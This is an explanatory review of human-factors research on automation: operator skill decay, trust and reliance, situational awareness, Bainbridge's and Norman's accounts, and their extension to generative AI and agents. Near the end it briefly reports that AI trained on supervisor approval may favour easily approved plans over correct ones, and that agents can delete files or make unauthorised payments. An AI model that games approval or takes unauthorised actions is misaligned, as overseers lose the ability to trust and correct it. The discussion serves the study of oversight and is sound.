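# Skill loss, inappropriate trust and poor situational awareness in automated work

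## What automation does to an operator's job

Automation is technology that does work a person used to do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which covers both an autopilot and a program that drafts contracts. Automation rarely removes people from the work altogether. Someone is still responsible for the flight, the patient or the code, and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) call that person the operator. For more than forty years, they have recorded three problems among operators: people lose the skill of doing the task themselves, they trust the machine too much or too little, and they lose track of what is going on. The early cases came from control rooms and cockpits, later ones came from cars, and the same problems now appear among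 people who work with artificial intelligence (AI).

### From flying to watching

An airline pilot on a long flight may steer by hand for only a few minutes after take-off and a few more before landing. In between, the autopilot holds the height, speed and heading that the crew have entered. The pilot reads the instruments, talks to air traffic control, changes the settings when the route changes, and takes back the controls if something goes wrong. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) calls this traded control, in which a person hands a task to a machine, supervises the machine, and occasionally resumes the task. The moment of resuming is called the takeover. Under shared control, the person and the machine act at the same time, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both apply force to the steering wheel.

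Supervising an autopilot is easier than flying for most of a flight, but people do it badly. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) cites a classic experiment in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a display for rare events for more than about half an hour. The workload is also uneven. An autopilot copes with the conditions its designers foresaw and may disconnect abruptly outside them, so the pilot can get the aircraft back just when it is hardest to fly, with several alarms sounding. De Winter and colleagues recall that the psychologist Paul Fitts had noticed this kind of abrupt failure by 1951. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely under overload, while human switchboard operators still connected most calls at busy times.

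A China Airlines flight in 1985 shows how taking over from an autopilot can go wrong. One engine of the Boeing 747 lost power while the autopilot was on. The autopilot lowered the left wing to correct for the imbalance, which hid the problem from the crew. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled to the right and plunged 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Slides hosted by NASA list the flight as a failure to monitor an otherwise reliable system.

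Ben Morrison, who studies how pilots' skills decline, says in Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* that a pilot sometimes has several minutes to detect and diagnose a problem, while a driver often has to respond sooner.

### Skill and awareness

Manual skill is the ability to do a task without automation. For a pilot, this includes judgement as well as physical control, such as recognising that the aircraft is losing speed, working out which instrument is wrong and deciding what to do. Skill decay, often called "deskilling" in the literature, is the loss of such an ability through lack of use. Sellen and Horvitz stress that mental skills fade along with physical ones, and that airlines therefore introduce faults into simulator sessions so that pilots practise diagnosis as well as handling.

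A trainee who has always had the machine to do a task may never learn to do it, which is called never-skilling. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from skill loss, because a pilot who flies poorly by hand may have forgotten how or may never have had enough practice. Experiments that could tell the two apart are scarce, as de Winter and colleagues explain, because one group would have to give up the automation for a long period while another kept it.

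Situational awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. On the China Airlines flight, these meant seeing that one engine was producing less thrust, realising that the autopilot was compensating for it, and expecting the aircraft to roll once the autopilot stopped. Researchers can measure all three levels by pausing a simulation and asking the operator about the situation.

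Operators also have to keep track of the machine itself. An autopilot has many modes, and some mode changes happen automatically. A pilot who is mistaken about which mode is active may take an action that suits the mode they have in mind but not the one that is running. Human-factors researchers call this a mode error.

An operator is "out of the loop" when they no longer take part in control and therefore detect and handle trouble late or badly. The NASA slides divide this into failing to notice that something is wrong and failing to understand what it is. The two failures need different remedies. A louder alarm may help a pilot who has not noticed a problem, but it does little for one who has noticed and cannot work out the cause.

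### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's belief that the machine will do what is needed in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the act of following the machine or leaving the task to it. In the scheme that Lee and See adopt, what people know about a machine shapes their attitude to it, that attitude shapes what they intend to do, and circumstances determine whether they do it. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the act, so they don't always match. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because setting it up would take too long. Another may doubt the autopilot and use it anyway because they have even less confidence in their own flying. An experiment that records only what people do therefore cannot measure how much they trust the machine.

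Safety depends on appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. More trust is no improvement if the machine's performance does not justify it. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between trust and what the machine can do. They add that trust should be specific. A pilot may have good reason to trust an autopilot in level flight but little reason to trust one of its landing modes in a strong crosswind, so a single level of trust would be wrong for one of them.

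The field's terms for these errors come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). "Misuse" is overreliance, or following a machine that is wrong, and "disuse" is underreliance, or rejecting or switching off a machine that is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for at least a day after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley's third term, "abuse", is when designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation.

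They trace much disuse to false alarms. Even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a system detects 99% of dangerous conditions and wrongly sounds in 1% of safe ones. If one check in a thousand involves real danger, 100,000 checks produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who starts to ignore the alarms is responding to experience, but about one in eleven still signals real danger.

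Overreliance takes two main forms. Complacency is checking an automated process less often than its reliability warrants, as when a pilot stops looking at the engine gauges because the autopilot has always worked. Automation bias is using a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a pilot shuts down an engine because a warning system recommends it, without looking at the gauges that would contradict it. Both involve failing to look, and a 2021 slide presentation from the National Academies places both at Endsley's level of perception.

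The definition of complacency depends on how much checking the situation warrants. Checking takes time and attention, which an operator with other duties has to ration. Lee and See note one proposal under which infrequent checks of a reliable machine are close to optimal, because they balance the effort of looking against the chance of a failure. On that view, a missed fault does not by itself prove complacency. One would first have to establish how often a sensible person would have checked.

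### How the problems reinforce one another

If an autopilot has worked on every flight for years, the pilot reasonably trusts it more and checks the instruments less often. The pilot then misses some small faults, and because unnoticed faults cannot lower trust, trust may keep growing. Lee and See describe this as a closed loop, and it can also work in the other direction. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot leaves it off, learns little about what it can do, and gains no reason to trust it more. Small differences in first impressions can therefore lead one operator to use automatic control almost all the time and another to use manual control almost all the time.

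Pilots who check the system less often see fewer signs that something has changed, so they are less aware of its state. Spending less time at the controls also weakens their skill, which further reduces their awareness. Sellen and Horvitz point out that people build an unspoken understanding of a system by acting on it and seeing what follows. A pilot who seldom acts therefore has less understanding to draw on when a number on the display starts to fall.

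Losing skill should then make the operator rely more on the machine, completing the cycle, but the evidence for this last step is mixed. In experiments that Lee and See review, operators with little confidence in themselves were more inclined to leave a process to the automatic controller. But confidence is not the same as skill. In another study they review, students were more confident than pilots and handed fewer tasks to the automation, which they tended to distrust, perhaps because they knew it less well. A pilot who hasn't noticed their skill fading might keep flying by hand as confidently as before, which is also dangerous.

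Automation does not always reduce awareness. De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which automated driving improved it when drivers had a reason to stay attentive. The likely explanation is that drivers who don't have to steer have more attention for the road. The circle is therefore only a tendency, and much depends on how operators use the attention that automation frees.

### Stages and levels of automation

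Automation's effect on an operator's job also depends on which parts of the task the machine does. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed dividing a task into four stages, any of which a machine can perform. The examples here come from medicine, which uses automation at all four stages.

| Stage | What the machine does | Medical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information acquisition | Gathers data | A bedside monitor records heart rhythm and blood oxygen |
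| Information analysis | Combines data into an assessment or forecast | Software turns the readings into a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection |
| Decision selection | Proposes or chooses a course of action | A prescribing system recommends an antibiotic and a dose |
| Action implementation | Carries out the action | An insulin pump delivers the dose |

Within each stage, the level of automation is how much of the work the machine does. At a low level, the prescribing system lists every suitable drug and the doctor picks one. At a higher level, it recommends a single drug. Higher still, it places the order unless the doctor objects within a set time, and at the top level it orders without asking. Stage and level together make up the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting on it. The routine-failure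 trade-off is the much-tested claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance in normal operation but worsens it when the automation fails.

The stage also affects how easily operators can judge the machine. A doctor can check a monitor's reading against the patient's condition, whether or not the doctor relies on the monitor. A controller that carries out actions is harder to judge, because operators can see how well it works only while it is in use. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason trust in a controller does not fully recover when its reliability improves. Operators who have gone back to manual control do not see the improvement.

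The scheme's stages and levels are a good way to describe what a machine does, but a less certain guide to what its operator will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, David Kaber, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail there. They want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations and towards the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

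### What changes with learned AI

Older automation mostly follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas learned AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, derive their behaviour from patterns in large amounts of data. This makes their errors harder for the operator to predict. Sellen and Horvitz point out that these systems are probabilistic and tend to produce plausible but sometimes false output. In studies of older machines that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results harmed trust more than a large but constant one, and people would go on relying on a faulty machine if they knew about the fault beforehand. A pilot can learn that a certain mode misbehaves in certain conditions, but a doctor who consults a language model has no comparable list of faults, and a wrong answer may read as fluently as a right one.

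The reasons behind an output are also harder to inspect. According to Lee and See, people base their trust on a machine's record, how it works, and what its designers made it to do. When nobody can easily follow how a system reached its answer, the operator has to rely on its record and stated purpose, and a good record on common questions may be weak evidence that it will answer a rare one correctly.

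Automation can also take over judgement. An autopilot handles much of the flying but leaves most of the larger decisions to the crew, whereas a language model can draft a diagnosis, a legal argument or a whole program. The operator may then lose, or never develop, the ability needed to check the machine's work. In 2023, Sellen and Horvitz worried that people who leave such work to AI may only ever develop a shallow understanding of their subject, though they wrote that very little was known about the effect on cognitive skills. Rule-based programs were giving doctors advice long before language models existed, but a single system can now take over more judgement, in more kinds of work.

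Researchers agree far more about these problems than about their cause. Some, following Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), blame a division of work that leaves people to monitor the system and handle emergencies. Others blame poor design, or object that using words like "complacency" blames operators for faults in the system. Still others doubt that a human fallback is worth keeping.

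## The view that the division of work causes the problems

The oldest of these accounts blames the way designers divide work between people and machines. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued that automating a process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, managers, designers and regulators had called for taking operators, and their errors, out of such systems. Barry Strauch, in a 2017 retrospective also titled *Ironies of Automation*, counts Bainbridge among those who explained why this would make matters worse. Strauch had investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, and he compares her argument with what went wrong in several of them.

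### What the designer leaves behind

Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient and wants to design them out. Designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The plant also still needs an operator to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen to suit a person or to belong together, and the operator often gets little support for doing them.

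In an automated plant, the work left to people is mostly watching the automatic system and dealing with its failures, either by taking over or by calling someone more experienced.

### Taking over

Physical skills deteriorate without use, and Bainbridge thinks this is particularly true of fine control over how much to adjust a process and when. A skilled operator raising the temperature of a process makes few adjustments, and the temperature climbs smoothly to its target. A novice overshoots and then overcorrects, so the temperature swings around the target. Experiments have since measured how fast these control skills fade.

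Gain is the size of a correction relative to the error. Suppose a tank is 10 degrees too cold and the operator adjusts it once a minute. An operator who corrects 80% of the error each time leaves the tank 2 degrees too cold, then 0.4. One who corrects 150% makes it 5 degrees too hot, then 2.5 too cold, and the temperature settles after some swinging. At 250%, the tank becomes 15 degrees too hot, then 22.5 too cold, and the swings keep growing. Each correction multiplies the error by one minus the gain, so the error grows once the gain passes 200%. If the operator acts on a reading that is a minute old, this limit drops to 100%.

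Skilled operators avoid much of this delay by acting on what they predict the process will do. Operators who are out of practice have to wait and see what each adjustment does. If the reading looks odd, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the correction. Undoing their own mistakes also adds to their work when something is probably already wrong with the process. Bainbridge concludes that a person taking over needs more skill than average and a lighter workload, but a formerly expert operator who has only been monitoring may have the skill of a novice.

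Strauch finds an almost exact match in an accident on the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. The second mate saw the ship making unexpectedly large turns under its automatic navigation system, switched the system off and steered by hand. The turns grew until the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. The mate may have lacked practice, but he also didn't know that the captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea conditions and raised the steering limit to silence an alarm before handing over to him. The case shows how a takeover can set off an oscillation, but not whether skill decay was the reason.

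Diagnosing a fault also takes knowledge of how the process behaves. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that readers passed an exam in and have ignored since. She adds that this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback about whether it worked. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom without suitable practice will not understand or remember much of it.

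Calling a supervisor doesn't help if the supervisor is out of practice too. After an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, controllers in Canada thought the alarms were caused by a gap in the flow of oil, which hilly terrain can produce. They twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, forcing more oil out through the break. Strauch reports that the supervisors they called in accepted this explanation. The mistake lasted more than 17 hours, and over 800,000 gallons of oil spilled.

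An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. This consists mostly of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, for example that a tank will be full in twenty minutes and that a valve must open before then. The picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Someone who suddenly has to take over an automated plant has not had this preparation, and must act on minimal information until there is time to check and think.

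### Watching

Bainbridge calls it "humanly impossible" to watch for rare faults on a display where little happens. Her evidence is the half-hour limit on attention, which she took from the psychologist Norman Mackworth. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Mackworth began work in 1943 on why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found a robust decline in detection after the first half hour, and urging people to pay attention made no difference. But a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for a watch with breaks and feedback.

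Researchers still dispute what declines. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, how well a watcher can tell a signal from the background, from the criterion, how sure the watcher must be before reporting one. A stricter criterion leads to fewer reports of real signals and fewer false alarms. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop attending for a while. This also lowers both counts, and is hard to distinguish from a combination of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. The answer matters to designers because a clearer display does little for someone who has stopped looking at it.

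There is little evidence from real workplaces. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four real-world studies of the decline, compared with 608 papers on the subject in a medical database. In one, radar operators did worse after 30 minutes when looking for submarines and after 45 when looking for aircraft, but the brief report does not give the number of people tested. Another found no decline among 16 radar operators who had simulated aircraft mixed into their live traffic. Laboratory studies support the half-hour limit well, but it is a less certain guide to any particular job.

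Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the system. Someone must then notice when the alarm fails, but an operator will not check it closely if it has worked well for a long time. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her last objection to monitoring applies even when the operator is fully attentive. Designers install a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, so no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging that.

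### Borrowed skill and the price of success

Bainbridge argues that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned from manual work before automation, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. If she is right, a trial that puts experienced staff in charge of a new machine will make the arrangement look safer than it is. The weakness will appear only when those staff retire, because their successors will never have learned the skills (never-skilling), rather than having lost them (skill decay).

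Her other conclusion is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Frequent alarms give operators daily practice, but when a plant almost never needs their help, training has to supply all of it. Managers have reason to invest little in training, because the operators of a system that seldom fails seem to need little preparation. Strauch observes that training costs money and earns none, so companies have little incentive to exceed what regulators require. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots often learned to use the automation on their own during ordinary flights.

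### Bainbridge's remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for fading skill is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Bainbridge expected some managers to find this laughable, and recommended simulator practice where they did. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Strauch notes that in the Michigan case, simulator training had become routine and left the controllers unprepared for the real rupture.

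She recommended alarms for rare events that someone must notice quickly, and "alarms on alarms" if necessary. But too many flashing lights will confuse an operator. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and several alarms sounded at once. According to Strauch, the alarms interfered with the pilots' efforts to find the cause, and everyone on board died.

Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Fitts had listed gradual failure as an advantage of people over machines, but she did not want machines to copy it, because a slow decline is hard to spot. A good controller compensates for a developing fault and so hides it, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines flight. She therefore wanted the automation to monitor for unusual movements as well as correct them.

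She argued that if operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this loses some of the efficiency it was meant to provide. The work of checking can also outweigh the benefit of the computer's help. In one study she cites, a system performed worse with that help because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's too.

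### The automation conundrum and AI

Mica Endsley, who divided situational awareness into three levels, argues in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that the more automated and reliable a system becomes, the less aware its operators are and the less likely they are to be able to take over. She calls this the "automation conundrum". According to *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, she says the conundrum lasts as long as the system needs human oversight and intervention. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments has tested a closely related claim, the routine-failure trade-off.

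The conundrum is a tendency, and Bainbridge had already cited evidence of exceptions. In one study, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal. But they planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because the autopilot freed them to think about it.

Automation can make a system safer even if the conundrum holds. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its operators recover from 90 of the failures, leaving 10 accidents. If a better machine fails 10 times a year and its out-of-practice operators recover from only half of the failures, 5 accidents remain. Aviation accident rates fell as automation spread. Strauch recalls two or three major airline accidents a year in the United States around 1983, but when he wrote, the latest fatal jet crash there was in 2013. He attributes part of the improvement to better equipment,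 procedures, oversight and training, so we can't tell from these figures how much automation contributed.

Endsley argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that all of Bainbridge's problems carry over to AI, and adds five more. One of them, that AI is "still not that intelligent", described the systems of early 2023, and much of it no longer applies to later ones. The others do not depend on the AI being weak. A system that learns is hard to inspect and may change after its operators have formed an idea of how it works. Its biases are hidden, and people who see its recommendation tend to look for evidence that confirms it, so they are not an independent check. A fluent answer also leaves out signs of reliability, such as where the information came from.

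Endsley's remaining irony concerns people's ability to compensate for losing track of a situation. Operators who notice can slow down and look for more information, but people judge their own awareness badly. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found that self-ratings of awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both could be true, since awareness may improve at some moments and lapse at others.

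Other researchers have applied the ironies to generative AI. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift from producing work to evaluating it. In one early experiment it reviews, programmers using the AI assistant Copilot failed to finish tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Assistants have improved greatly since, so the speed comparison is out of date. The programmers' explanation for their trouble with debugging is less dated. They said they had no intuition about where a fault might be in code they had not written. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) found similar worries about lost skill among user interface designers, alongside much optimism. It drew on articles and Reddit discussions, which record what designers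 expect rather than how their skills have changed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of its evidence comes from people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays, so it bears less directly on those whose main job is supervision. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible danger that Bainbridge's fixed controllers did not pose. Developers often train AI on human approval, so if tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right, which would make the next supervisor's job harder. One of their remedies is to plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether people catch them, but Bainbridge had warned that artificially raising a computer's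 failure rate would lead operators to distrust it.

### How much depends on a fast takeover

Bainbridge thought some processes needed a person ready to take over and others did not, depending on how quickly a process fails and how easily it can be stopped.

| How the process behaves | Bainbridge's advice |
| --- | --- |
| It can stop simply and cheaply | Shut it down automatically |
| It can run on for several minutes while someone works out what is wrong | Let the operator shut it down |
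| It allows time for only a few actions | Have the operator practise responses until they are automatic, and let the machine do the rest |
| It fails within seconds, without warning | Use a reliable automatic response; if none is possible and failure would be unacceptable, do not build it |

Losing the skill to judge how much to move the controls, and when, matters only when someone has to control a moving process by hand. Not knowing the current state of the process matters only when they have to act at once. Both conditions apply to flying an aircraft, but neither applies to checking a contract drafted by an AI system, which a lawyer can put aside until the next day.

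Other parts of the argument hold even when a system can stop safely. Extra time is of little use to people who cannot diagnose the fault. The pipeline controllers had 17 hours, and their worst decision was to run the pumps. An automatic shutdown also works only if the machine detects that something is wrong, and a fluent but false answer would not trigger it. Stopping an AI agent does not undo what it has already done, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can delete files or make unauthorised payments. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI systems interact, and that these systems may therefore also need limits set before deployment.

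Bainbridge's claim that nobody can check the computer applies to checking in real time. Without a deadline, a person can retrace a decision if the machine's method allows it. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. For example, anyone can look through a proposed timetable for clashes. But judging a medical diagnosis may take nearly as much expertise as making one, in which case the claim holds even without a deadline.

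The argument assumes that people must remain responsible for rare failures. Bainbridge expected this to last, because automating some operations would cost more than it was worth and the public would not accept dangerous systems with no people involved. Both reasons could weaken as machines become cheaper and people get used to them.

Even where every premise holds, the division of work may not be the main cause. In 2013, a Boeing 777 struck the edge of a runway in San Francisco while flying about 20 knots below its intended speed. Its pilots believed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was maintaining the speed. Their airline discouraged even occasional manual flying, which fits Bainbridge's account. But Strauch also reports that Boeing had not told airlines that the autothrottle could stop controlling speed in certain circumstances, and that the only sign of the change was a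 small visual cue. Donald Norman had argued in 1990 that inadequate feedback of this kind, rather than automation itself, causes the problems.

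## The view that poor design causes the problems

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted most of what Bainbridge had described. But he argued that automation usually does its own work well and gives people too little information about what it is doing. He wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting on high-risk work, and the Society published it in 1990.

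### Three flights

Norman's first example is the China Airlines flight of 1985, on which the autopilot hid a loss of engine power from the crew. In his account, the power faded slowly, and the aircraft rolled only when the autopilot could no longer compensate. The autopilot moved the pilots' own control wheel, so in principle they could have seen the correction growing, but nothing drew their attention to it. The NASA slides list this flight as a failure to monitor, whereas Norman blames the lack of feedback.

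His next case comes from a report that an airline captain sent to a NASA safety database in 1987. The aircraft had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer, who managed the fuel, noticed that the level in the number 3 tank was falling, although all three engines were drawing from number 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, and then saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming off the wing, and the load was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been compensating for the imbalance without alerting the crew.

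Neither pilot had noticed the wheel's position until the second officer spoke up. Norman later took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer there also missed the wheel's position, although he had read the report.

The last case involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, killing the captain. The first officer had remarked that the approach was too low and got no answer. The captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever answered, so his silence was not unusual. But he was incapacitated, and may already have died of a heart attack. United Airlines had studied this situation in a simulator by having captains feign a subtle incapacity during an approach. The other pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the simulated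 aircraft hit the ground. Norman concluded that people fall out of the loop when the machine or colleague flying the aircraft does not communicate.

### The autopilot and the first officer

Norman then asks readers to imagine a captain who hands the aircraft to the autopilot, and the same captain handing it to a first officer who flies by hand. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated either way. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot corrects for it without alerting the captain. The first officer would also correct for it, but would probably mention having to correct more and more, and wonder aloud why. The captain could then look for the cause while there was still plenty of time. The captain gives up the controls in both cases, so if Norman is right about the outcome, giving them up cannot be the only reason a captain using the autopilot misses the problem.

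This is a thought experiment whose result Norman supplied himself, although he planned to run it in a simulator. The Cape Cod crash shows that human colleagues can also fail to communicate, so the comparison assumes a good first officer in a crew that communicates. It also assumes that the captain still knows how to fly. A timely remark helps only a pilot who can act on it, and Bainbridge expected that ability to fade.

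### Less intelligent or more so

Norman blames the problems on automation of intermediate intelligence. An autopilot can take over the flying, but it cannot handle every abnormality or keep the crew informed as a colleague would. He wanted designers to make it either less intelligent, so that pilots would do more of the flying and notice changes, or more intelligent, so that it would detect and report when it was correcting more than usual. He thought "overautomation" was the wrong diagnosis because the machines were not powerful enough.

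Designers understandably leave feedback out, because the automation works without it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps an aircraft's wings level can complete the task without showing the crew what the device is doing. The crew need to know this only because equipment fails and unexpected things happen.

The usual substitute is an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold. Suppose an autopilot can turn the wheel by at most 20 degrees and has to add one degree a minute to offset a leak. An alarm at 18 degrees gives the crew two minutes' warning. An alarm at 5 degrees gives them fifteen, but if gusty weather often calls for 5 degrees, most of the alarms will be false. Norman wanted continual, unobtrusive comment instead, and admitted that nobody knew how to provide it. A programmer could easily write a monitor for the wheel or for fuel loss, but the next fault would involve some other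 system. Detecting it would take a machine that could work out how the aircraft's systems affect one another. Language models can now phrase a remark much as a colleague would, which removes part of the difficulty, but they still have to pick out the anomalies worth mentioning and omit the rest.

In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) apply the feedback argument to AI. They propose buttons, switches and knobs that both the user and the automation can move, so that a control's position always matches the system's state. A light switch would flip when a home automation program turned off the lamp. A button for connecting a generator to the power grid would become easier to press as the generator synchronised with the grid. The idea has reached early prototypes, but nobody has yet shown that such controls help. Norman's cases are a reason for caution, because the control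 wheels on those aircraft already moved in this way and the pilots missed it.

### Automation surprises

Feedback matters even more when a machine has many modes. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) draw on their own studies of airline pilots, including simulator experiments, and on surveys and incident reports. They define an automation surprise as the automation doing something the crew did not expect, or failing to do something they did expect. Pilots described these moments with questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

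A surprise begins with a gap between what the crew think the system is set up to do and what it will do. A pilot may have selected the wrong mode, or the system may have changed mode on its own because of an earlier input, its internal logic or outside conditions. Woods and Sarter call the second case an indirect mode change. The autothrottle that stopped controlling speed before the San Francisco crash is an example. Crews generally notice the gap when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew do not fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

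Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, found similar weaknesses on dashboards. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a green steering-wheel symbol turned grey when the steering system was switched on but not working properly. If the change makes no sound, a driver who is watching the road, as these systems require, will probably miss it and find out when the car begins to drift.

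Designers can find some of these traps before anyone uses the machine. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby describes both the machine and the operator's mental model of it as sets of states, with rules for moving between them. A program then searches for sequences of events that make the two diverge. Suppose a driver thinks a lane-keeping system is either on or off, while the real system has a third state in which it is on but cannot detect the lane. The search would find a sequence in which the driver switches the system on, the road markings fade, and the driver still believes the car is steering itself. The designer could then make the third state more obvious or change the instructions. But the search can only find conflicts with the mental model that someone has written down, and drivers' actual mental models vary.

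Better displays will not prevent every surprise. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro distinguishes surprises that come from a poor understanding of the machine from those that come from missing information about its state, and argues that no single remedy will work for both. Dekker (2019) still considered such surprises a significant safety concern in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, two decades after Woods and Sarter's report.

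Few of these surprises end in accidents, and Woods and Sarter give the pilots much of the credit. Pilots warn each other about awkward features, work out ways around them, and restrict their use of the automation in difficult situations. This makes it harder to separate the design account from Bainbridge's. If skilled pilots are making up for poor design, its faults will do more damage as their skills fade, and the resulting accidents will have both causes. Training may not make up for poor design either. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the systems took more time to learn than the airlines had, so pilots learned some basic modes in training and the rest on the job.

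### Designing for appropriate trust

Feedback can also correct an operator's trust. Lee and See base trust on a machine's performance (what it does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers intended it for). Designers can support all three by showing the machine's past results and the intermediate steps behind an answer, in a form operators can follow, and by explaining the machine's intended uses.

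Trust should match the machine's ability (calibration) and vary with the task and circumstances (specificity). Lee and See also consider resolution, or how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. If a hospital's programs range in accuracy from 60% to 95%, but a doctor's trust in them ranges only from 80% to 85%, the doctor's trust has poor resolution.

As an illustration, suppose a program reads X-rays correctly for 95% of adults and 60% of children, while a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time for both. If 800 of every 1,000 scans are of adults, the program is right 88% of the time overall. A doctor who expects it to be right 99% of the time trusts it too much, and one who expects 60% trusts it too little. A doctor who expects 88% is well calibrated on average but will follow the program for every patient, because 88% is better than 80%. The errors depend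 on when the doctor follows it:

| When the doctor follows the program | Errors in 800 adult scans | Errors in 200 child scans | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Always | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| For adults only | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The doctor who knows only the program's correct average accuracy makes 40 more errors than one who knows that the program is weak on children. A screen that showed only the overall figure of 88% would be accurate but would still lead to those errors. Showing separate figures for adults and children would help prevent them.

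People can trust a machine too much or too little even when the information it gives them is accurate. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, report that trust changes gradually and sometimes depends on the colours and layout of a screen. An attractive design can therefore raise trust in a machine that has not improved. They also explain how the display misled the crew of the *Royal Majesty*. When the ship lost its satellite signal, the navigation system began estimating its position from speed and heading. The electronic chart kept placing the ship on its intended course and did not show that the data had become less reliable. The crew followed the chart and missed the lights on the shore and the changed colour of the water.

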